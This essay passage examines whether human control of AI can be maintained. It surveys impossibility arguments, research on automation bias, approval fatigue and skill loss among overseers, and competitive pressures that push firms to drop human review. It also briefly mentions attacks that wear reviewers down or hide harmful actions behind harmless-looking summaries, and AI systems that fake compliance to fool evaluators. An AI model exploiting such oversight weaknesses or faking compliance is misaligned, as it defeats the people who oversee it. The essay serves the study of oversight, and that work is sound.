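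The main difficulty is stating formally what to prove. A company can state precisely that no script may delete a customer record, but The Decoder, a technology news site, raised the problem of how anyone would formally specify "don't let humanity go extinct". A proof also depends on assumptions about hardware. *Abstraction boundaries and bubbles of legibility* gives the example of a saboteur who flips bits in a processor with a hair dryer, which would invalidate every theorem about the software. The essay still calls verification of complex digital systems overwhelmingly valuable.

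Alfonseca and colleagues reject formal verification for superintelligence because it works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think that an AI system able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. But developers could leave the AI system unverified and instead prove properties of a gate between it and the world. The Decoder describes a proposal in which DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a security check. Such a gate would need much less information than the AI system that designed the DNA, though it would stop only the dangers that someone had specified. Even a generally pessimistic analysis that Yampolskiy quotes rates a module that restricts an agent's actions as "marginally more feasible" than verifying the agent.

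Aguirre also cites results from computer science, but he does not take them to rule out formally verified systems. He doubts that developers will build such systems, for reasons that do not depend on any theorem.

### Yampolskiy's combined case

Yampolskiy combines such results into a single argument. He surveys thirteen fields, from control theory to astronomy, and argues that solving the control problem would contradict several established impossibility results.

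He begins with his own paradox, in which someone gives a fully obedient AI system the order "Disobey!" Obeying this order means disobeying, so the system violates it either way. No system can therefore follow every possible order. No employee can either, but employers lose nothing, because nobody needs a self-contradictory order carried out.

Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability is that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This is persuasive about specific actions in unfamiliar situations. But a weak chess player who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict losing, and can be sure that the grandmaster's bishops will move diagonally. Overseers mostly need predictions like the one about bishops, which concern what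 a system cannot do. Yampolskiy also accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

Roman Yampolskiy defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. One argument for it is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can never fully understand a mind with many more. However, an overseer may need only a partial explanation, such as which data a system used or which rule it broke. A hostile system could leave whatever matters out of a partial explanation. That is a reason to verify explanations, but it doesn't prove they are useless.

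Yampolskiy accepts that safety researchers could get around Rice's theorem by designing a particular system instead of facing an arbitrary one, but he doubts that they will get the chance. A leading machine-learning conference draws more than 10,000 people, and its safety workshop perhaps 100. He calculates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as their colleagues, the first general AI would have at most a 9 per cent chance of being designed for safety from the start, and would otherwise be an arbitrary system. Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build the first general AI, and developers who neglect safety still don't choose programs at random. What they build may be very hard to verify, but the argument then depends on how developers behave rather than on mathematics, so it belongs under the competition premise.

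These arguments deny that people can have perfect obedience, prediction or understanding. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* similarly denies that people can have complete control, defined as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. Even together, these limits show only that control can't be guaranteed. To show that control will fail in practice, Yampolskiy would need a minimum probability of failure, which the theorems don't supply. He writes that the best people can achieve is a "probabilistically safe system", which could describe a very safe one.

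Yampolskiy would answer that any risk of extinction is too much, and that every security system eventually fails. The arithmetic supports him if the annual risk stays constant. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37 per cent, and it approaches zero as time goes on. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and overseers learn fast enough to halve it every year, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent.

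### Machinery that maintains itself

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the writer Remmelt Ellen argue that the risk must instead rise towards certainty. Their theory of substrate-needs convergence concerns machinery that makes all its own parts and no longer needs people. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, concludes that such machinery can never be compatible with biological life.

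The argument starts from the fact that parts wear out, so the machinery has to keep making replacements. *The convergent dynamic we missed* lists the mines, chemical plants and factories this would require. The parts and their code change over time, and variants whose effects help them last and multiply become more common, whether or not any AI system intends it. Hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do, so the machinery gradually changes its surroundings to suit itself and kills people in the process. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

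According to this theory, even an AI system that wanted to protect people would fail to do so. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that any system can sense, model and act on only part of its environment. Ellen adds that tracking the side effects of one component takes several components, which have side effects too.

The theory assumes that variation arises faster than it can be corrected, and that conditions that suit the machines are bad for people who share their environment. A commenter on *The control problem: unsolved or unsolvable?* objected that machines need not stay on Earth, and that evolution has produced symbiosis before. Ellen answered the first point by saying that some machines would remain even if others left.

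The assumption about correction looks the weakest. Engineers can protect code by storing three copies of every bit and using the majority value. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted between checks, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100 million, and nobody has to trace what caused the errors. This method could greatly slow the evolution of code. It would not remove heat or poisonous waste, but breathable air and a tolerable temperature are easy to measure, and they are the kind of essential variables Ashby thought a regulator should hold steady. A machine economy might still be too powerful for people to correct, or have goals that conflict with theirs, but neither problem would make safe machinery impossible in principle.

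The theory also doesn't apply while people run the mines and chip factories, because they can choose which machines to make. Ellen accepts this point for aeroplanes, which people produce and can therefore select to suit human needs.

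## How people perform when they supervise automated systems

The main problem for people who supervise machines is noticing when a usually reliable system has gone wrong, and then responding. No theorem describes this problem, but psychologists and engineers studied it in cockpits and chemical plants long before anyone supervised an AI agent, and they found that people often do it poorly. Supervisors' attention lapses, and they accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias). They get so many requests for approval that they stop reading them (approval fatigue). They also lose, or never acquire, the skills they would need to recognise a mistake.

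These failures don't all support the collapse claim, which requires human control to fail *because* systems become more complex, through greater volume, difficulty or coupling. If an overseer fails because the job is badly designed, redesigning the job might fix the problem.

### What automation leaves people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the work of operators in automated industrial plants. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can. This leaves operators with the tasks the designers don't know how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

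Experiments on vigilance had shown by 1950 that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants required operators to keep a log to make them pay attention, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

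Taking over is no easier. A practised operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. An operator who has only been monitoring may have become a novice again, and has to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. The operator also has no time to work out what the plant is doing. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone responding to an alarm cannot do.

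These problems can arise even with simple machines. People stop paying attention because faults are rare, and better automation makes faults rarer. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Inattention could well get worse as AI improves, but the cause would be reliability rather than complexity, and a more reliable system also needs human intervention less often.

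Bainbridge recommends that a plant shut down automatically when a shutdown is simple and cheap. Operators should control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. For failures that develop within seconds, she calls for a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

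### Automation bias

A pilot may miss a fault because no warning came on, or follow a false warning without checking the other instruments. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attribute both errors to using automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking about it.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI system getting worse. Each of the 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. For each recording, they saw a recommendation from an AI system that the researchers described as 96 per cent accurate. The researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90 per cent were correct in the first block of ten recordings, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and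 none in the last.

The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they must have overruled 58 per cent of them and did not follow the system blindly. But half of the participants also judged each sound before they saw the recommendation, and the accuracy of those unaided judgements did not decline, so the bad advice was making people less accurate than they were alone. Only six of the 48 participants volunteered afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

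In the last block, physicians who formed a view before seeing the AI's recommendation scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for those who saw it straight away. Schlicker and colleagues had expected forming a view first to help, because it makes people think about the case before the machine's answer can anchor them. They tentatively suggest that physicians' confidence in their own unaided judgements fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those judgements were as good as before.

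The experiment has limits. Eighteen of the participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants heard recordings in a quiet room, with no patient to examine or other tests to consult. Reliability always fell quickly and in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so they cannot say which change mattered more in that block. Real malfunctions may be subtler than an AI system that is always wrong, and tired physicians with a full waiting room may be worse at spotting them.

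Asking physicians for their view first may still help the hospital, even if it doesn't help the physicians. Suppose a physician working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and that the physician's mistakes are independent of the system's. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, the two disagree on 26 per cent of recordings. If the system is always wrong, they disagree on 80 per cent. A hospital that recorded both answers could see the disagreement rate triple even if no individual physician had noticed anything. Schlicker and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals and developers use monitoring tools to look for malfunctions across many cases, since a physician treating patients under time pressure is less able to do this.

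Expertise gives some protection in other settings. A Columbia University article, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and reduced their accuracy by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong. Physicians did not follow this pattern. The heart-sound results are a reason not to assume that experts are generally safe from automation bias, but the strength of the bias clearly depends on the person and the task.

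### Approval fatigue

AI agents commonly ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, which puts their users in the loop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains some of the largest measurements of this kind of oversight. It reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that people are careless.

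The company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

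Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check. The testers were also not working on code they cared about, and people may look harder when a mistake would delete their own work. Fatigue could explain why the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17 to 5 per cent over a session, but they already missed about five in six near the start. Fewer approval requests would therefore help, though probably not enough.

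The form of a request for approval may matter more. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command, so the difference is not a fair test of attention, but it does suggest that people exercise judgement when they are asked to make a meaningful decision.

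According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point either bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites earlier measurements in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. These users have moved from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and can intervene. Their interruptions show that they are still watching, but the measurements don't establish whether they interrupt at the right moments.

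An attacker could also exploit reviewers' fatigue, a threat that the operators Bainbridge described did not face. The Singapore Consensus describes how researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or to give them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Loss of skill

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran randomised experiments on whether programmers who use AI learn enough to check its work. In the main experiment, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python programming library none of them had used. Half had an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution on request, and the rest worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

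The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs most to catch errors in AI-written code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and probably learned by having to resolve them. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

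Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of working with the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
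| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so stronger programmers may have asked better questions. Taken at face value, though, the results are encouraging for the oversight case, because people who asked only conceptual questions scored far higher than people who delegated everything and took only about an eighth longer. The extra time would probably be greater with a modern coding agent, which saves more time when its user leaves it alone. Shen and Tamkin also expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because users don't have to think about what to ask.

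The experiment measured whether people gained a new skill over about an hour. In a study of colonoscopies, Budzyń and colleagues found evidence that people lose skills they already have. Doctors found growths in about 28 per cent of procedures before their clinics introduced an AI tool, and in about 22 per cent of those they performed without the tool afterwards, according to The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports that the study covered 1,443 procedures without AI. The study was observational, and the doctors were performing about twice as many colonoscopies after the tool was introduced, so they may have paid less attention to each one.

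The fixed-capacity premise is only that unaided human capacity doesn't grow. If people who rely on AI become worse at checking it, their capacity shrinks, and the gap widens faster than the collapse claim requires. But when the clinics bought an AI tool, doctors got less practice working without help, while colonoscopies became no more complex. A hospital can decide how much of that practice its doctors get. Airlines already give pilots special training to maintain skills they would otherwise lose by relying on autopilot.

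### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine these failures into one argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use an AI agent have to do their own work and also judge whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe. The agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Some experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. The more people rely on such shortcuts, the less they practise the careful checking that oversight needs.

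Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals from users, including approvals. A tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary more readily than one that raises problems. If the developer counts that approval as success, training will favour more such summaries, which make later users less careful, even if no one intends this. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure how strong the loop is in practice.

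Their proposed remedies fall into six groups. Developers can add friction at important moments, for instance by asking users to record their own decision first or to say what evidence would change their minds. They can reserve approvals for decisions that need human judgement and group related actions into one review. Employers can monitor how well oversight works, for example by planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. They can also choose reviewers who know the subject and do not benefit from approving, and reward them for scrutiny instead of output.

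The heart-sound experiment is evidence against asking people to decide first as a way to improve individual decisions. But Mitchell and colleagues also value the audit trail this leaves, and the disagreement calculation above supports them on that point. Planting errors is promising because it works even when reviewers haven't noticed that their judgement has deteriorated. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An employer could reduce this problem by telling reviewers that some errors are tests. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to judge performance.

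They also respond to the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They think better explanations and logs would help, but that reading them takes mental effort, which is already in short supply, and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. They do not accept that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated the advances this would need.

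Mitchell and colleagues' slogan is somewhat stronger than their evidence. Much of that evidence concerns people who let AI do their work, and the programmers who questioned their AI assistant learned a good deal. People seem to lose skill mainly when they delegate work without engaging with it. Mitchell and colleagues are right that current agents make this easy, but in proposing remedies they also assume it is avoidable.

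### Human oversight as an excuse

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they all assume, without testing it, that people can provide the oversight required. The evidence suggests that they can't. Green argues that these policies also do harm, because an agency can point to the human reviewer to justify using a faulty or controversial algorithm, and no one has to fix the algorithm or ask whether the agency should use it at all. Green would instead require agencies to show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight they propose.

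Governments still rely on human oversight as a safeguard. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that putting a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default answer in American public-sector AI policy, from the White House's national framework to state bills.

In Green's account, the people who review government algorithms have only nominal control over them. Yet many of these algorithms, such as those that produce a single risk score, are simple compared with an AI agent. If control over them is already nominal, growing complexity can't be the reason. Green's argument challenges the assumption that a law requiring human oversight is enough to create it, but doesn't rule out oversight that works under better conditions.

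### Conditions under which oversight improves

Research on pilots provides some evidence about those conditions. When Mosier and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios with automation failures, making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, and it may exist because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. The study suggests that professional culture matters, and that telling people they are accountable isn't enough to make them feel responsible.

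Interface design can also help, despite the disappointing result with heart sounds. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that making people think before they accept an AI recommendation can reduce overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, which gives companies a reason not to build them.

Automation can also improve human performance when it takes over the right work. In studies that Bainbridge reviews, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but overall control in a demanding cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. Pilots in an aircraft emergency reported planning more when the autopilot was on, presumably because it freed them to think. These studies measured control and planning, not error detection, but they show that automation doesn't always leave people less able to cope.

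*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) combines such findings into a framework for effective oversight, defined as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. This requires people with the knowledge, skill and motivation for the task; technology that shows them what they need to know, such as how uncertain the system is; and an organisation that gives them time and clear responsibilities. Overseers must be able to understand when to act and to act effectively. If they are responsible for harm but lack the power to prevent it, they provide only an illusion of control.

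The framework also divides oversight among several people. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI system's report on one patient, a developer might look for declining accuracy over thousands of patients, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain the system. By the framework's standard, the physicians in the heart-sound experiment had too much to do, because they had to both diagnose patients and detect a failing system from a few dozen cases.

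Success also needs to be defined in advance. Schlicker and colleagues offer two standards: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In the first block, the physicians scored 81 per cent with a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, so their involvement made the results worse. In the later blocks, they did better than the failing system, which gave some protection against its errors, but worse than they would have done without it. They therefore met the first standard but not the second.

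### Poor jobs and complex systems

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, sorts the influences on automation bias into users, technical design and organisations. Most of the failures above can be explained by these influences without appealing to complexity. Listening for a heart murmur is an old skill, a clearly dangerous command is readable, and anyone who has to watch a blank display for long enough will lose concentration. None of these experiments varied the complexity of an AI system while keeping the reviewer's job the same, so they can't show how much of the failure is due to complexity.

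Of the things that weaken human supervision, volume has the best evidence, because people refused fewer dangerous commands after many requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster and in greater numbers than people can review. This can begin long before anything visibly fails. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each request, and each agent makes 20 requests an hour. Six agents take up the whole hour, and sixty agents leave three seconds per request. Training or motivation won't make three seconds enough. The employer could let most requests through without human review, but that would help only if something else could pick out the ones that matter.

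Coupling between agents creates a problem that a reviewer can't solve by reading a single agent's output, however carefully. Mitchell and colleagues point out that when several agents share a task, one may fail to pass on information that another needs, or fail to ask for information it needs itself. Each agent's work can still look reasonable to the reviewer.

The most troubling of Bainbridge's ironies arises when the decisions are difficult. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, then asks a person to check them. The person can't follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check them. Bainbridge calls this checking "an impossible task". The problem is the strongest support in this research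 for the claim that human control collapses, because no amount of rest, training or goodwill would remove it.

It is also an argument rather than an experimental result, and it applies mainly to checking the decisions themselves. An operator who could never choose the best settings for a chemical reactor can still see that it is overheating, though perhaps too late to prevent damage. Bainbridge also suggests avoiding the problem by having the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. A company that did so would give up some performance to keep human oversight, and its competitors might not be willing to do the same.

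## Competition and dependence as reasons control is given away

According to the competition premise, companies that keep their AI slow enough for people to follow lose to competitors that don't, so partial control disappears even where it is technically possible. Because the premise is about incentives, it could hold even for simple systems that people fully understand.

Suppose two insurers use AI agents to settle claims. At first, staff check every payment, which takes two days. One insurer stops checking and pays within minutes, and customers start moving to it, so the other stops checking too. Neither now needs many claims handlers, so the experienced ones leave, nobody trains new ones, and the procedures for settling claims by hand go out of date. Some years later, both insurers discover that their agents have been treating certain customers unfairly. They want to switch the agents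 off, but they no longer have the staff or procedures to pay claims without them.

Competition explains why the insurers stop checking, and dependence explains why they can't easily start again. The argument that control collapses requires both, because if the insurers could rebuild their claims departments in a month, dropping review would be a mistake they could correct.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this could happen across whole economies. AI systems begin by writing emails and end up running departments and supply chains. Once they set the pace of business, companies need still more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills to take back command. Control passes to AI through many small decisions that each save time or money, without anyone seizing power. Switching the AI off would then cause enormous disruption, as switching off a power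 grid would.

They offer no data on how far this has gone, and the comparison with the grid also suggests that people can depend on a system without losing control of it. Society can't do without electricity, but engineers still run the grid and can disconnect parts of it. There is also some sign that companies can reverse course, though at some expense, while experienced people are still available. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will rehire 30 per cent of the employees they replaced with AI by 2029. Some senior staff have already returned as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that replaced them.

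### The economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over society even if no AI system seized power and each system did what its owner asked. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The main reason is that all three need human work and thought to run, and AI could remove that need.

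People earn money by working and spend it on what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labour's share had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI does most of the work, people lose their main source of income and with it much of their say in what the economy produces. Firms that insist on strict human oversight may become uncompetitive. Workers and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so human ability can shrink before automation happens.

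Until now, an ideology that destroyed its followers would run out of people to spread it, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could spread such an ideology without human followers. Sydney, the volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, is an early and mostly harmless example of how this could happen. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

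States need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have a reason not to oppress them too harshly. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded mainly by taxes from AI to states funded mainly by oil, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

The state could try to correct the economy, for instance by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from AI can also use the money to influence the state, as tobacco companies did for decades.

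The weakest step in the argument is the inference that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need. Retired people do little paid work, yet many countries pay them generous pensions. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But retired people can vote and have working relatives, and Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. These cases suggest that good institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them, but they don't show that people could build such institutions once that dependence has ended.

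Kulveit and colleagues also describe a wider loss than the collapse claim does. Each insurer's directors could fully control their own AI agents while people in general lost influence over the economy, and better oversight of individual systems would not prevent that.

### Decisions at the speed of war

Competitive pressure to give up control should be hardest to resist in war, where a delay can get people killed. Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College writing in a personal capacity, make this case in the essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. American policy is that a human is always responsible for the use of force, but Hill and Gerras think "humans with AI" will probably work in some kinds of operation and almost certainly not in high-intensity war.

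Sensors and autonomous weapons will require more decisions, and faster ones, than people can make. A queue forms, and each delay leaves later decisions more out of date. People then improvise to clear the queue, perhaps by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without proper scrutiny, or changing the system's settings without permission so that it decides more by itself. In the television episode behind the essay's title, two women can't wrap chocolates as fast as the conveyor belt delivers them, so they hide the rest in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders a faster belt. Overseers who hide that they can't keep up may likewise get more to oversee.

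The essay's best evidence comes from Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", which is clearly nominal control. However, the time pressure seems to have come from the length of the target list (an intelligence officer spoke of another 36,000 waiting) rather than from an enemy with faster machines. If so, commanders could have allowed more time.

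Civilian workers improvise in similar ways. OpenAI relies on hundreds of contractors to grade its models' answers, and McClune cites a report that several lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

### A game between two firms

A small game shows when competition makes firms give up review. All the figures are invented. Suppose each of the two insurers earns 12 million dollars a year before the costs of review and of AI failures. Review costs an insurer 2 million. If only one insurer reviews, it also loses 4 million in business to its faster rival. An insurer that drops review expects AI failures to cost it 5 million a year. The table gives annual profits in millions, with the first insurer's profit first:

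| | Second insurer keeps review | Second insurer drops review |
|---|---|---|
| First insurer keeps review | 10, 10 | 6, 11 |
| First insurer drops review | 11, 6 | 7, 7 |

An insurer earns 1 million more by dropping review, whether or not its rival does the same. The two are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop review and earn 7 million each, although they would have earned 10 million each if both had kept it.

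An insurer that drops review gains 6 million, made up of 2 million in saved costs and 4 million in business, so dropping it is profitable as long as the insurer's expected losses from failures are lower than that. If those losses are above 6 million, both insurers keep review even without a regulator. If they are below 2 million, both insurers do better without review, though their customers may not.

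An expected penalty of more than 1 million makes keeping review the better choice for each insurer, whatever its rival does. If inspectors catch only one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 10 million. A promise between the insurers doesn't change the payoffs, but it can hold if they compete year after year and each can see what the other is doing. An insurer that breaks the promise gains 1 million this year, then loses 3 million in every later year once its rival follows. Breaking it is worthwhile only if the insurer values next year's money at less than a quarter of this year's. Secrecy weakens such a promise, and so does a race that one side expects to win outright, because the winner wouldn't face retaliation in later years.

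Dependence makes the timing of a penalty important. Suppose both insurers have already dropped review, and rebuilding a review team costs 5 million. With an expected penalty of 2 million, an insurer that restores review gains only 1 million a year, so it needs five years to recover the cost. The same penalty would have kept review in place if it had been introduced before the insurers dropped it.

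### Selection for dependence

Independence from AI can also disappear without anyone deciding to give it up, if those who keep it grow more slowly. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this as natural selection. In one part of the paper, people either keep the ability to manage without AI or rely on it. Independence costs them a fraction *c* of their offspring in normal times. With probability *p* in each human generation, AI fails, and then only independent people have offspring. If each person of a given type is independent with probability *f*, that type's long-run growth rate is:

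*p* log[*f*(1 − *c*)] + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives *f* = *p*/*c*, capped at 1. If the chance of failure is 12 per cent and the penalty for independence is 30 per cent, selection favours 40 per cent independence.

Lo and Zhao then assume that people can restrict the spread of harmful AI systems only in proportion to their average independence. They also assume that helping people reduces an AI system's own growth, so helpful systems outgrow selfish ones only if the penalty for selfishness is greater than that reduction. In their example, helping reduces growth by 20 per cent, and the penalty would be 50 per cent if everyone were independent. Control therefore requires more than 40 per cent independence.

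Whether selection preserves that much independence depends on how often AI fails. Suppose developers replace their AI systems every year, and each year's systems have a 1-in-100 chance of failing. Over a human generation of 25 years, the chance of at least one failure is 22 per cent, and selection favours 74 per cent independence, which is more than enough. If the annual chance is 1 in 500, independence falls to about 16 per cent, which is far too little. More reliable AI thus leaves people less able to control it, much as Bainbridge found that better automation leaves operators out of practice.

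These results rest on the strong assumptions that people inherit independence as a trait, that an AI failure wipes out the offspring of everyone who relies on AI, and that people never penalise the wrong AI system. Selection among people also takes generations, whereas a company can drop human review in a few months. The basic logic probably still applies to companies, since those that pay for backup staff grow more slowly until they need them. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and suggest that institutions may have to preserve more independence than selection would.

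Two other results in the paper are relevant to the insurers. Checking how AI systems behave can be a public good, because the people who do it carry the burden while others share the benefit. If everyone shares the benefit equally, selection eliminates the checkers. Penalties can also be too strong. Evaluators who make mistakes sometimes punish systems that really comply and miss those that spend resources on faking good behaviour. In one example, real compliance wins only if the penalty cuts a system's growth by between about 12 and 56 per cent. Weaker penalties favour open selfishness, and stronger ones favour faking. A regulator could face the same problem with the insurers, since a heavy fine might encourage them to employ reviewers who approve everything.

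### When failures are punishment enough

Competition also discourages carelessness. An insurer whose AI agents keep making mistakes loses customers, and an army whose weapons hit its own soldiers fights worse. This pressure works best when failures are frequent and visible, and when the party that caused them bears the harm.

A firm has less reason to prevent a rare disaster when the damage would exceed what the firm is worth. Suppose dropping review creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of 100 billion dollars of damage, or an expected 100 million dollars a year. A firm worth 1 billion dollars can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only 1 million dollars a year. States may be no more careful. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. By contrast, before the first atomic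 bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

Firms may also drop review because it doesn't work. A company would give up little control by abolishing approvals as ineffective as those in Anthropic's coding study.

### A rule for every rival: Article 14

A law can change the incentives for all competitors at once. The human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers every provider that sells high-risk AI systems in the EU, so a company can't avoid it by moving abroad.

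The duty does not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, largely because the technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Even then, the law may not keep review in place. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the companies that use their systems. Those companies must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, but *Regulating AI Agents* finds no clear duty to put the specified measures into practice. An insurer could buy an AI system with a well-designed stop button but give no employee the time to use it. AI agents also don't automatically count as high-risk. The paper acknowledges that oversight can be costly and can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works alone. McClune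 objects that nobody says exactly how to comply with the oversight duty or enforce it.

### The 2026 pacing proposals

The developers of the most advanced AI are in a similar position to the insurers, because each may fear that a rival will get ahead while it spends time on safety. In September 2026, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all of them to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. They would negotiate it jointly, and third parties could verify compliance, so each developer could see whether its rivals were keeping to it. The letter presents the framework as an addition to government action.

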